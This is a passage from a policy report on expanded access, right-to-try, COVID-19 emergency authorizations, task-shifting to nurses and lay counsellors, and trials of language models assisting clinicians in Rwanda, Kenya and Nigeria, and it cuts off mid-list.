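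In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access for a patient and 14% had tried to use right to try. The survey counted attempts, so it does not show how many patients got a drug. But it suggests that many doctors who want an experimental drug choose to go through the regulator, even though this involves more paperwork.

### The case for right to try, and the case against

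Supporters mainly argue that people who are dying should be free to decide which risks to take, and they have never relied only on numbers. The Act ends with the caveat that it "will not, and cannot, create a cure or effective therapy where none exists".

Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the libertarian Cato Institute, backed the law in 2018 but now writes in *Reason* that the right exists mostly on paper (Singer 2026, *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?*). A year after the Act passed, one of the patients named in its title, who had the nerve disease ALS, still could not get treatment because companies declined to provide it. But Singer still supports the idea, arguing that delay is often the worst outcome for a dying patient and that a regulator that makes patients wait for proof is also rationing access.

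Singer also says the campaign helped indirectly, by drawing attention to expanded access and pushing the FDA to simplify its application. Bateman-House, a critic of the law, agrees that the campaign drew attention to expanded access. She says some patients may have been helped, but through a route that was already open to them. The FDA received about 1,200 single-patient expanded access requests a year from fiscal 2010 to 2015 and nearly 2,300 in fiscal 2023, although the earlier count may leave out some biological products. It is unclear how much of this growth the campaign caused. The agency proposed its shorter form in early 2015, after several states had passed right-to-try laws but years before the federal law.

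Critics thought the Act took away protections and gave patients little in return. Four former FDA commissioners warned that it would set a dangerous precedent for vulnerable patients, and the main American society of cancer doctors opposed it. Under right to try, neither an ethics board nor the FDA has to review a case before treatment begins, though the board might notice a consent form that overstates a drug's benefits, and the FDA might know of a death in another trial. The FDA's proposed reporting rule also would not require companies to monitor patients actively for serious side effects, according to Pink Sheet's *Passive Adverse Event Approach Is Key Facet Of US FDA's Right-To-Try Rule*.

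There is little evidence on whether the law has caused the harm that critics feared, because so few people seem to have used it and the FDA publishes no summary of what happened to them.

### Why companies refused

The 99% approval rate is a share of applications, not of everyone who wanted a drug. An application can succeed only if the company has agreed to supply the drug, so the figures mostly leave out patients whom companies turned away. They also leave out patients whose doctors never applied. Advocates quoted in Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access INDs* see the near-perfect rate as a sign of trouble because it suggests that barriers stop many people from asking.

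Even so, the FDA turned down only 158 single-patient applications in five years. Lurie says companies are "by far" more likely to refuse than the agency is. Lurie used to work for the FDA, and nobody can check the claim directly because companies do not have to disclose how many requests they receive or refuse. But the Right to Try Act was a rough test of it, because removing the FDA's veto should have led to much wider use if the veto had been the main obstacle.

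Companies have several reasons to refuse requests for experimental drugs. In early trials they make only small amounts of a drug, and they do not know how many requests will follow if they grant one. In March 2014 the family of Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old with cancer and an infection that no antibiotic had cleared, asked Chimerix for an experimental antiviral. The company declined. Its chief executive said that any access had to be fair to everyone, and that diverting staff from the trials could delay approval for hundreds or thousands of others. After Hardy's story reached millions of Americans, Chimerix changed course and he got the drug. A patient without a public campaign would probably have been refused.

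Many companies also want the regulator involved. Of 29 drug makers that Congress's audit office surveyed for a 2019 report, 19 said publicly that they would consider requests from individual patients. Bodie notes that 13 of those 19 required a regulator to review the request. A company that hopes to sell its drug must eventually satisfy the FDA, so it gains little by avoiding the agency now.

Singer accepts that companies are the ones refusing but attributes much of their caution to the FDA, which controls final approval, so they avoid anything that might jeopardise it. The FDA says it knows of no case in which harms under expanded access prevented a drug's approval, and of several in which data from such patients helped. This reassured some companies but not others. The Act limits the FDA's use of outcome data, which should have eased the fear further, yet companies still supplied few drugs.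 This suggests that other obstacles matter at least as much, although the evidence is limited because the FDA can still use the data when safety is at stake.

Singer would go further and have independent organisations assess experimental drugs without the power to ban them, much as Palmer and Schwan propose for mental health apps. This would weaken one reason companies have for refusing to provide the drugs, but it would not increase the supply of a scarce drug or pay for the staff to distribute it. Singer does not think the law should force companies to take part.

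Neither compassionate use nor right-to-try gives a company much reason to supply a drug. The company can recover its direct costs, but it takes on extra work and the risk of a public failure. A 2025 Montana law lets companies profit from supplying drugs that have completed only Phase 1. This may persuade more companies to take part, but it also gives them a reason to oversell the drugs to people who have few ways of judging them.

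## What happened when evidence standards were lowered in an emergency?

Particular patients or groups can request an experimental drug through expanded access or right to try. In a declared emergency, the FDA can allow nationwide use of an unapproved product on evidence too weak for approval. Congress created this power, called emergency use authorization, in 2004, largely with terrorist attacks in mind. The FDA used it hundreds of times during the COVID-19 pandemic, with very uneven results.

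### From declaration to revocation

According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) must declare that circumstances justify emergency use before the agency can authorize it. The declaration must rest on an actual or potential threat from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, such as a new virus or a nerve gas. Even a severe shortage of therapists would not qualify.

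The FDA then considers each product separately. It may authorise one only if it concludes that:

1. the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
2. it is reasonable to believe, on all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective";
3. the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
4. no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

The second condition is the main concession, because small studies, animal experiments or laboratory results can be enough to meet it. The third allows officials to count unproven benefits, but they must also count potential harms that have not yet been observed. Under the fourth, an approved product counts as unavailable if there is too little of it to meet the need. The same reasoning applies to professional services, so a good therapist with a six-month waiting list would count as adequate but unavailable.

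Each authorization comes with conditions. As far as the emergency allows, the FDA must make sure patients know the product's status, its main benefits and risks, how much remains unknown, and that they may refuse it. The usual rules on informed consent do not apply. The maker of an unapproved product has to keep records, and someone has to monitor and report harms. The FDA can also restrict who gives the product, who receives it and how the maker advertises it.

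The FDA reviews authorizations periodically and can revise or revoke one if the product proves ineffective or the balance of risks changes. If an authorization lasts more than a year, the agency must explain to the sponsor in writing what is preventing approval. Every authorization ends when the Secretary ends the declaration that supports it, though patients who have already started treatment may continue if their doctor thinks it necessary.

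### Hydroxychloroquine: many doses, few answers

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for patients hospitalised with COVID-19 who could not join a trial. The evidence was slight, as the FDA (2020) later recounted. The drugs acted against the virus in laboratory tests. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients described improvement compared with an unspecified control group. A French study of 20 patients found that the virus declined faster with hydroxychloroquine, but it did not assign patients to treatment at random. Doctors were already prescribing both drugs widely, which threatened supplies for clinical trials and for patients who took them for other diseases.

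Clinicians were supposed to report what happened to each patient. By late May the national stockpile had sent state and local authorities about 2.4 million week-long courses of hydroxychloroquine. The FDA did not know how many of these had reached hospitals, and it had outcomes for only 1,763 patients, about 32% of whom had died. That death rate is almost useless for judging the drug, because there was no comparison group to show how many would have died without it.

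The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, 79 days after granting it. Its scientists had concluded that the suggested doses were unlikely to stop the virus and that much higher doses would be too toxic. They also found the results of a large British trial persuasive.

### How RECOVERY got an answer

The trial, called RECOVERY, started recruiting on 19 March 2020, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. That was nine days before the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine. RECOVERY randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. On 5 June its investigators closed the hydroxychloroquine arm. *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a review of the evidence, reports that in the final results 27.0% of the 1,561 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 on usual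 care. Allowing for chance, the results fit anything from a 3% reduction in the risk of death to a 23% increase, so a worthwhile benefit was very unlikely.

RECOVERY assigned hydroxychloroquine to fewer patients than the 1,763 whose outcomes American clinicians reported, but its investigators learned far more because they had a fair comparison. Trial size also mattered. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* reports that the median of 26 hydroxychloroquine trials had only 95 patients, and that RECOVERY supplied 47% of all the patients.

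The organisers could recruit so many people because they asked very little of hospital staff. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-page information leaflet, 20 minutes of training, and a one-page form when a patient joined. Staff completed a second form when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days. Most of the remaining data came from national health records, linked through each patient's NHS number. At the peak, 185 British hospital sites took part.

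On 16 June, the day after the FDA's revocation, the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. By April 2023 the trial had enrolled more than 48,000 people and, by Buccheri and colleagues' count, produced 13 results that changed practice.

A trial like RECOVERY would be harder to run for a therapy chatbot. RECOVERY's doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug, but that matters little when the outcome is death. People who know they have been given a new app may report feeling better for that reason alone. The United States also has no equivalent of the NHS number for tracking people across providers. Legal tools may be easier to test this way, since court records show whether a tenant was evicted or a debt claim succeeded.

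### Convalescent plasma: a treatment without a comparison

Plasma from people who have recovered from COVID-19 contains antibodies, so doctors hoped it would help those who were still ill. From April 2020 the Mayo Clinic ran a national expanded access programme for plasma, with federal support but no randomized control group. More than 70,000 patients had received plasma through the programme by 23 August, when the FDA issued an emergency authorization.

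Researchers therefore compared treated patients with one another. Those who got plasma rich in antibodies, or got it early, died less often than the others. The result was encouraging, but patients treated early may have differed in other ways, and the comparison could not show whether plasma was better than no plasma. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients, then apologised. He had mistaken a relative difference in death rates between groups of treated patients for the share of all patients saved.

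The FDA also faced political pressure. It had put the authorization on hold because the evidence was weak, and President Trump condemned the delay, according to West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021) in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*. The FDA issued the authorization within days.

RECOVERY again settled the main question. *A randomized placebo-controlled trial of convalescent plasma for adults hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that RECOVERY enrolled more than 11,000 people in its plasma comparison and found no improvement in survival. The smaller trial described in that paper stopped recruiting six days after RECOVERY's results appeared in March 2021. Plasma may still help some people with weak immune systems, and the FDA limited its authorization to this group in December 2021. If the American programme had randomly assigned even a tenth of its patients to usual care, doctors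 might have known much of this in the summer of 2020.

### Antibody tests: sold first, checked later

On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without even an emergency authorization. A company only had to check its own test, notify the agency and tell users that the FDA had not reviewed it. The agency limited these tests to certified laboratories, expecting the staff there to spot bad tests.

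By the end of April, 164 commercial manufacturers had notified the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. Some made false claims or falsified data. Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it mistakenly believed could diagnose current infections, according to West and colleagues. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, meaning the test would correctly clear 97% of people without antibodies, but the real figure was close to 20%.

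On 31 March, 113 members of Congress urged the government to get the tests out quickly. Nine days later, a House subcommittee complained that the FDA was letting companies sell them without review.

On 4 May the agency set minimum standards and gave manufacturers ten days to submit their data. A test had to detect at least 90% of past infections and correctly give a negative result to at least 95% of people who had not been infected. Tests that met these standards could still easily mislead. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had the virus, a test that just meets the standards finds 45 of them but also wrongly flags about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the positive results are false. Someone who takes a false positive as proof of immunity may stop taking precautions, which would leave them less safe than if they had not been tested.

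The FDA eventually removed more than 200 tests from its list, but it did not recall those already sold. Two of its officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later called the original policy "flawed" and wrote that, in hindsight, they would have required review from the start.

*Waiting for Certainty on COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (Weinstein, Freedberg and Hyle, 2020) argued at the time that officials should weigh the harms of using an imperfect test against the harms of doing nothing. Delay had already done harm, as American public health laboratories could not test for the virus itself until the end of February. But the argument only supports accepting tests with known flaws, because officials cannot weigh the harms of a test without knowing its error rate. The March policy let companies sell antibody tests before anyone independent had measured their error rates. The May standards still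 allowed many errors, but they required companies to show how often their tests were wrong.

### Vaccines: an emergency authorization after large trials

The COVID-19 vaccines went through the same legal route with far better evidence. The FDA told companies in 2020 that it expected a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases, and later asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. Pfizer's trial had more than 43,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. The placebo group had 162 cases of COVID-19 and the vaccine group had eight, which amounts to 95% protection. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later.

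The law did not require trials of this size. The FDA asked for them anyway, probably because the vaccines were meant for hundreds of millions of healthy people, who had much more to lose from a bad product than a patient already in intensive care. Similarly, an AI tool for people who have spent months on a waiting list might need less evidence than one advertised to everyone.

Even large trials can miss rare harms. The FDA authorised Janssen's vaccine on 27 February 2021, after a trial of about 44,000 people. In April the government paused its use because six of the nearly seven million people who had received it, all women, had developed an unusual and dangerous kind of blood clot. The FDA later restricted the vaccine. After Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines were authorised, most people in the placebo groups of their trials chose to be vaccinated, so the trials lost much of their value. Authorising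 a product early can therefore make it harder to gather the evidence that would justify keeping it authorised.

### Who may lower the standard of care?

Emergency authorization deals with products, but hospitals also need rules for when they run out of beds, nurses or ventilators. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, proposed such rules under the name "crisis standards of care." It expanded them in 2012.

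The Institute described three levels of care. In *conventional* care, a hospital uses its normal space, staff and supplies. In *contingency* care, it improvises, for instance by treating patients in a recovery room, but the quality of care stays roughly the same. In *crisis* care, the quality falls, and the aim shifts from doing the best for each patient to doing the most good with the resources left. Nurses may look after many more patients than usual, staff may do work outside their normal roles, and doctors may have to decide which patient gets the last ventilator.

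The state government formally declares the move to a lower standard of care, which also triggers legal protection for staff who follow the rules. Clinicians are not supposed to make this change on their own. Hospitals plan which warning signs will prompt each step. Where possible, a separate team decides who gets scarce treatment, so that doctors do not have to choose between their own patients. Before lowering the standard, a hospital should try to borrow staff, find substitutes or transfer patients. The duties to be fair, open and accountable still apply, and care should fall no further than the shortage requires. As supplies and staff return, officials move hospitals back towards conventional care.

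### Shortages that do not end

Emergency permissions can last a long time. In June 2026 the HHS Secretary decided that circumstances no longer justified emergency use of COVID-19 products. The authorizations for devices, including tests, will end on 26 December 2026 and those for drugs and biological products on 29 June 2027, according to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). By then the declaration for drugs will have been in force for more than seven years. Protection from most lawsuits over COVID-19 products runs until the end of 2029, under HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024). FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*, the agency's current list, still includes tests for MERS, another coronavirus, under a declaration from 2013. The threat may well remain, and a permission that ends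 only when the threat does will last just as long.

A shortage of therapists or lawyers has no clear beginning and may last for decades. If a state permitted weaker services "until the shortage is over", it might never have to review that permission. It would need some other trigger for a review, such as a fixed date or a poor result.

A long shortage also weakens the argument that there is no time to gather good evidence. In March 2020 a doctor with a dying patient could not wait three months for results from the RECOVERY trial. Someone in distress today cannot wait for a chatbot trial either, but thousands of others will face the same shortage when the trial ends, and they will benefit from its results. A regulator can let a service start and require a comparison from the first day. If there are too few places for everyone on a waiting list, allocating them by lottery is fair and also creates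 the comparison group that the plasma programme lacked.

A service can be unproven, known to be worse than a professional, or both, and better evidence solves only the first problem. Emergency authorization is designed for unproven products, some of which, like the vaccines, turn out to be excellent, while crisis standards accept care that everyone knows is worse. If a trial shows that an AI service matches a competent professional, it no longer needs special permission. If the service proves useful but clearly worse, the case for it depends on professionals remaining out of reach, which the state can partly control. A hospital in a disaster must look for more staff before it lowers its standards. A state that applied the same rule to therapy would have to try to train and pay more therapists, which takes years and costs far more than permitting an app.

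## How did health systems make care by less-trained workers safe?

A health system with a long shortage of professionals can train more of them, but it can also move defined tasks from those professionals to workers with much less training. Health officials call this *task-shifting*. Tasks might move from doctors to nurses, for example, or from psychologists to local people with a few days' instruction.

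The World Health Organization (WHO) issued recommendations on task-shifting in 2008, mainly for HIV care. Antiretroviral drugs for HIV had become much cheaper, but many African countries had too few doctors to prescribe them. In South Africa, nurses staffed most primary care clinics but had no authority to start patients on the drugs, according to *Treatment Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Shifting Management of Stable ART Patients*. Most treatment sites were therefore at hospitals, and many patients died while waiting for a doctor.

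The WHO asked governments to define each new role and the skills it required, standardise the training, supervise the workers and give them somewhere to refer difficult cases. It also asked governments to change any laws that stood in the way. Task-shifting was meant to accompany efforts to relieve the shortage by training more doctors and nurses, not replace them.

### What surrounds the worker

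Because patients in Free State province were dying while they waited for treatment, the health department let some nurses prescribe antiretrovirals under a programme called STRETCH. *Task shifting of antiretroviral treatment from doctors to primary-care nurses* (Fairall, Bachmann and colleagues, 2012) describes how it worked.

STRETCH gave nurses two new tasks: starting patients on the standard drugs and renewing their prescriptions. Doctors still saw anyone who needed a tailored combination, a change of drugs or second-line drugs, which patients take when the first ones fail. Short training can be enough for a task this narrow, because a nurse who prescribes one standard treatment needs to know far less than a doctor who may have to treat any illness.

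The nurses followed a written protocol with step-by-step instructions for starting treatment, monitoring it and recognising patients who needed a doctor. The instructions for recognising those patients probably matter most for safety, because someone with limited training may not notice that a case is beyond their skills. The protocol gives them a list of signs to check.

These nurses were already qualified, and they had at least four further sessions on prescribing the drugs and spotting side effects. Lay workers start with much less training. In the pilot of the Friendship Bench, a counselling programme in Zimbabwe, they were trained for eight days (Chibanda, Mesu and colleagues, 2011, *Problem-solving therapy for depression and common mental disorders in Zimbabwe*). Counsellors in a trial in Goa, India, had three weeks of training followed by a six-month internship supervised by local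 mental health workers, according to *Community Interventions to Promote Mental Health and Social Equity*.

Supervision continued after the training. In STRETCH, senior nurses taught staff in their own clinics, and 24 doctors supported the 103 nurses who prescribed. Patients who did not meet the criteria for nurse treatment went to a doctor. Task-shifting therefore reduces the number of doctors a programme needs, but some must still be within reach, because referral only works if a doctor can see the patient.

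The nurses also needed legal authority to prescribe. *Task shifting and integration of HIV care into primary care* lists regulatory changes among the components of STRETCH, along with training, guidelines and local management teams. The province registered the prescribing nurses with its pharmaceutical department and authorised them to prescribe the first-line drugs. This conditional permission covered only those nurses and those drugs, and doctors kept the rest of their work.

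Clinics introduced the new tasks in stages. Nurses first took over renewals for patients already on treatment, and only later started new patients on it. Each clinic's staff set the pace, so clinics that were coping well could move faster.

### Nurses compared with doctors

Two large South African trials compared nurse care with doctor care. *Nurse versus doctor management of HIV-infected patients receiving antiretroviral therapy (CIPRA-SA)* (2010) describes a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The trial randomly assigned 812 patients at two clinics to have their treatment monitored by a nurse or a doctor. A doctor had started every patient on antiretroviral drugs.

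The investigators counted treatment as a failure if the patient died, dropped out or missed too many appointments, if the drugs did not control the virus, or if side effects forced a long break in treatment. By this measure, treatment failed for 48% of the nurses' patients and 44% of the doctors'. The rate of failure was 1.09 times as high with nurses, though allowing for chance, the true figure could be between 0.89 and 1.33. That whole range was below 1.40, the limit the investigators had set for accepting the nurses' care.

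That margin is generous. The result is consistent with a failure rate a third higher among nurses' patients, and a stricter investigator might have called it inconclusive. Ten of the nurses' patients and 11 of the doctors' died, which is reassuring, but there were too few deaths to rule out a real difference. The doctors were not HIV specialists. According to aidsmap's *Nurse management of ART matches doctor care in South African trial*, neither group had much experience with antiretrovirals, and both received training for the trial. Doctors reported more serious side effects that led to a change of dose or drug, perhaps because nurses missed some or because doctors were quicker to act.

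The STRETCH trial was much bigger and had two separate aims. It randomly assigned 16 clinics to the programme and 15 to continue with prescribing by doctors alone. One aim was to find out whether nurses could control the virus as well as doctors did in patients already on treatment. After a year, 71% of these patients in the nurse clinics had an undetectable level of virus, compared with 70% in the others. The plausible range for the difference ran from 2.4 percentage points worse to 4.6 points better, within the 6-point limit the investigators had set.

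The trial did not show that extra prescribers saved lives among patients who had not yet started treatment. Fairall and colleagues had hoped they would, by shortening the wait. Of all such patients enrolled, 18.5% of those in the nurse clinics died, compared with 19.3% in the other clinics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients in the nurse clinics did benefit in other ways. Staff diagnosed tuberculosis in 20% of them, compared with 13% elsewhere, and more of them were still in care a year later.

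In STRETCH, doctors still started treatment for about three-quarters of the new patients in the nurse clinics, so the trial is weaker evidence about nurses working alone than it first appears. Doctors remained available in both trials, so neither shows how well nurses, or software, would do with no doctor to refer patients to.

Kredo, Adeniyi and colleagues (2014) reviewed the wider research in *Task shifting from doctors to non-doctors for initiation and maintenance* and concluded, from moderate-quality evidence, that shifting HIV care to trained and supported nurses or community health workers "probably does not decrease the quality of care". In one of the trials, trained field workers provided treatment in the community, and there was probably no difference in deaths compared with care led by doctors.

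*Improving retention in HIV care among adolescents and adults* describes an unfavourable South African study, in which stable patients who moved from doctors to nurses were lost to follow-up at a rate 36% higher than those who stayed with doctors. The patients were not assigned at random, and those who moved also went to a separate building, so the switch to nurses may not have been the cause. But patients who stop coming to the clinic may also stop taking their drugs, and comparisons of treatment quality can miss this.

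South Africa changed its guidelines in 2010 to let nurses start and manage antiretroviral treatment. *Treatment Outcomes and Costs of Providing Antiretroviral Therapy* later compared similar patients at a primary care clinic and a hospital clinic. After a year, 76.5% of the primary care patients and 74.2% of the hospital patients were alive and in care. The annual cost for each of these patients was $238 at the primary care clinic and $428 at the hospital. The study covered only one clinic of each kind, so some of the saving may reflect differences between their buildings and staff, but the lower cost did not come with obviously worse outcomes.

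### Lay counsellors compared with usual care

In most mental health trials, researchers have compared lay counsellors with whatever the local clinic already offered, rather than with specialists, because in much of the world people with depression have no specialist to see.

In the Friendship Bench programme, lay health workers in Harare teach problem-solving therapy, in which clients list their problems, choose one and work out practical steps to deal with it. Clients have up to six individual sessions and can then join a support group whose members also earn money together. The main trial took place in 24 clinics, and half of them offered the programme. According to *Trained lay health workers reduce common mental disorder symptoms of adults*, the other half gave usual care plus information about mental disorders, an assessment for antidepressants and referral to a psychiatric facility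 if necessary.

*Effect of a primary care-based psychological intervention* (Chibanda, 2016) reported the results of the trial. The 573 participants had all scored at least 9 on a 14-question list of symptoms. Six months later, the average score was 3.8 among people who had received counselling and 8.9 among the rest. In the counselled group, 14% had symptoms of depression, compared with 50% of the comparison group.

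Few treatments for depression do this well. Participants knew whether they had received counselling and reported their own symptoms, which may have inflated the effect, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap after six months. The trial shows that the programme was much better than what the clinics had offered before, but it included no psychologists, so it cannot establish that lay workers are as good as them.

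The Goa trial took a similar approach with 495 patients who had moderately severe or severe depression. All of them received enhanced usual care, meaning that their doctor knew their screening results and had guidelines for treating depression. Counsellors also offered one group six to eight sessions of behavioural activation, which helps people resume rewarding activities they have given up. Patel and colleagues (2017) found that 64% of the counselled patients were in remission after three months, compared with 39% of the others.

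An earlier trial in Goa, called MANAS, shows that the measured benefit of lay counsellors depends on the care they are compared with. Patel and colleagues (2010) placed counsellors in public and private clinics, where they worked with the clinic's doctors and a visiting psychiatrist. After six months, 66% of patients with a confirmed disorder had recovered in public clinics with counsellors, compared with 43% in public clinics without them. In private clinics, the figures were 64% with counsellors and 66% without. Private patients probably did as well without counsellors because their doctors already gave them more time and attention.

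van Ginneken, Chin and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of primary-level workers on people with mental disorders and distress*, brought together 95 trials from 30 low- and middle-income countries. Their review, the latest on treatment from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covers research up to June 2019. It reports many effects as standardised differences, which divide the gap between two groups by the normal spread of scores. Values from 0.2 to 0.5 count as small and from 0.5 to 0.8 as moderate.

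For adults with depression or anxiety, lay workers reduced symptoms by 0.59 compared with usual care in four trials with 798 people. In two trials, patients were also 29% more likely to recover. For women with depression around childbirth, the reduction was smaller, at 0.26. For children in humanitarian crises, lay workers probably made little or no difference to depression. The reviewers rated the certainty of these findings as low to moderate, so better trials could change the averages.

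The review has much less evidence on whether lay workers can match specialists. It compared the two for severe disorders such as schizophrenia, but the effect of lay workers on patients' symptoms was too uncertain to judge.

The SUMMIT trial, in the United States and Canada, compared non-specialists with specialists. It enrolled 1,230 pregnant women and new mothers with depression or anxiety, according to *Engagement, efficacy, and experiences of psychotherapy for perinatal populations*. Both kinds of provider delivered behavioural activation, in person or by video. *Bridges to treatment satisfaction* reports that, three months after joining, women treated by non-specialists had done no worse, within the trial's margin, than those treated by specialists. A specialist's extra training may therefore add little when the therapy is simple and well specified, though this may not hold for patients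 who have several disorders or are in immediate danger.

A regulator can draw different conclusions from the two kinds of trial. If nurses do as well as doctors in a trial, *v* is close to *q* in the earlier formula. Displacement then hardly matters, because a patient who sees a nurse instead of a doctor loses little, and the service can be open to everyone. A trial against usual care estimates *v* − *w*, the gain over what people would otherwise have had. It can justify sending a lay counsellor to a clinic that has no therapist, but not replacing an existing therapist.

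### Why some programmes disappointed

STRETCH failed to reduce deaths partly because the drugs ran out. From November 2008 to February 2009, the province started no new patients on treatment because it had exhausted its budget for antiretrovirals. Two of the 16 nurse clinics never started patients on treatment themselves because of problems with staffing and drug distribution.

Many nurses were also reluctant to use their new authority while they could still refer patients to a doctor. The health department also sent more doctors to clinics, especially to the comparison clinics. By the middle of the trial, 73% of the comparison clinics had a doctor on site who could start treatment, compared with 44% of the nurse clinics. This made it harder for the trial to detect a benefit, so nurse prescribing may still save lives despite the result on deaths. However, the trial does show that adding prescribers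 will not help much if something else is holding up treatment.

Trials also tend to provide more support than workers get once a programme becomes routine. Fairall and colleagues warned that nurse prescribing could be less effective without enough clinical and management support. *Clinical Mentorship of Nurse Initiated Antiretroviral Therapy in Khayelitsha, South Africa* reports that problems after the country adopted nurse prescribing nationally included a lack of mentors for newly trained nurses, poor drug supplies and inadequate infrastructure. Supervision is easy to cut because it costs money every year and patients rarely notice that it has gone.

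The Friendship Bench expanded to 36 clinics in 2016. *Optimising implementation strategies of the first scaleup* sets out a plan to classify these clinics by performance, find out why some did better than others and test ways of improving the weak ones. The original trial could not answer those questions. *Evaluating implementation research outcomes for a task-sharing mental health intervention* found strong evidence that the programme is acceptable and feasible, but all seven studies it reviewed came from Zimbabwe, so it is less clear how well the programme would work elsewhere.

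Pay is another weak point. Many community programmes have relied on volunteers, which makes them look cheap. The WHO warned in 2008 that countries could not sustain essential services with volunteers, and said that trained community health workers should receive adequate wages or other suitable rewards. Volunteers still have to earn a living, and when they leave for paid work, the programme loses their experience and must train replacements.

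A programme can also do most of these things well and still achieve little because few people use it. Amouzou and colleagues (2016) tested a large community programme in a randomized trial across 31 districts of Ethiopia's Oromia region. Salaried village health workers learned to treat pneumonia and other common childhood illnesses, and the care they gave was generally good. But parents brought them few sick children, and the share of ill children who received care from any provider rose no more than in districts without the programme. Over about two years, child deaths fell at similar rates in both groups.

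## Does AI improve care where clinicians are scarce?

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can check a health worker's plan in seconds for a few cents, so it might replace some of the supervision that task-shifting programmes struggle to sustain. But a model can answer medical questions well without improving a health worker's decisions, and better decisions may do little for patients who would have recovered anyway. Researchers have tested models' answers and their effects on decisions and health, often in African clinics. They have strong evidence that the answers are good and mixed evidence that decisions improve, but so far lack evidence that patients' health does.

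### Good answers to medical questions

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda. They compared the answers of five models (Gemini-2, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B) with those of local clinicians. Experts scored a sample of 524 answers on 11 measures, each out of 5. Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.48, and all five models beat the clinicians on every measure. Gemini-2 beat local general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still outscored the clinicians, and each answer cost less than a five-hundredth as much.

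This is good evidence that the models contain a lot of medical knowledge and can explain it. It is weaker evidence about what happens in a clinic, where a worker who overlooks a symptom will not think to ask about it.

People without medical training have even more trouble benefiting from a model's knowledge. A later revision of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises an Oxford-led randomized study by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. Those who used one of three language models were no better than a control group at choosing what kind of care to seek, and worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The models did well on their own, so anyone who had tested only the models would have expected a large benefit. Bean and colleagues found that people and models exchanged incomplete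 information, and that people struggled to use the models' suggestions. The scenarios were invented, however, and people might describe their own symptoms better than a fictional character's.

Expertise does not necessarily solve the problem. The same paper describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve 50 physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model performed strongly on its own.

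### Fewer errors in Nairobi's medical records

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. In January 2025 Penda gave about half of these clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which runs in the background of the electronic medical record. Whenever a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record to GPT-4o, which returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers optional advice. Red triggers a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician may ignore the advice.

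*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, a useful improvement that still leaves many errors.

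The improvement also depended on Penda getting clinicians to act on the software's alerts. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda found that clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see them. It then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached people individually and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. A clinic that bought the software without making this effort would probably see a smaller benefit.

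OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the records. Two physicians rating the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

A bigger difficulty is that the raters saw only the records. AI Consult reads the same records and flags gaps in them, so it could raise the ratings partly by getting clinicians to write more. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. Some of that must reflect better care, since a clinician may have to ask another question or take a temperature to fill a gap. But clinicians can also write a fuller note without changing the consultation. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with AI support said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four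 in ten patients responded.

### A second opinion in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, dealt with the problem of relying on records by having a physician see every patient. They worked at two private clinics in Kano with community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and are often the main provider in understaffed public clinics. The model was GPT-4, according to *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 660 patients went through the same steps:

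1. A health worker examined the patient and drafted a plan, including a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
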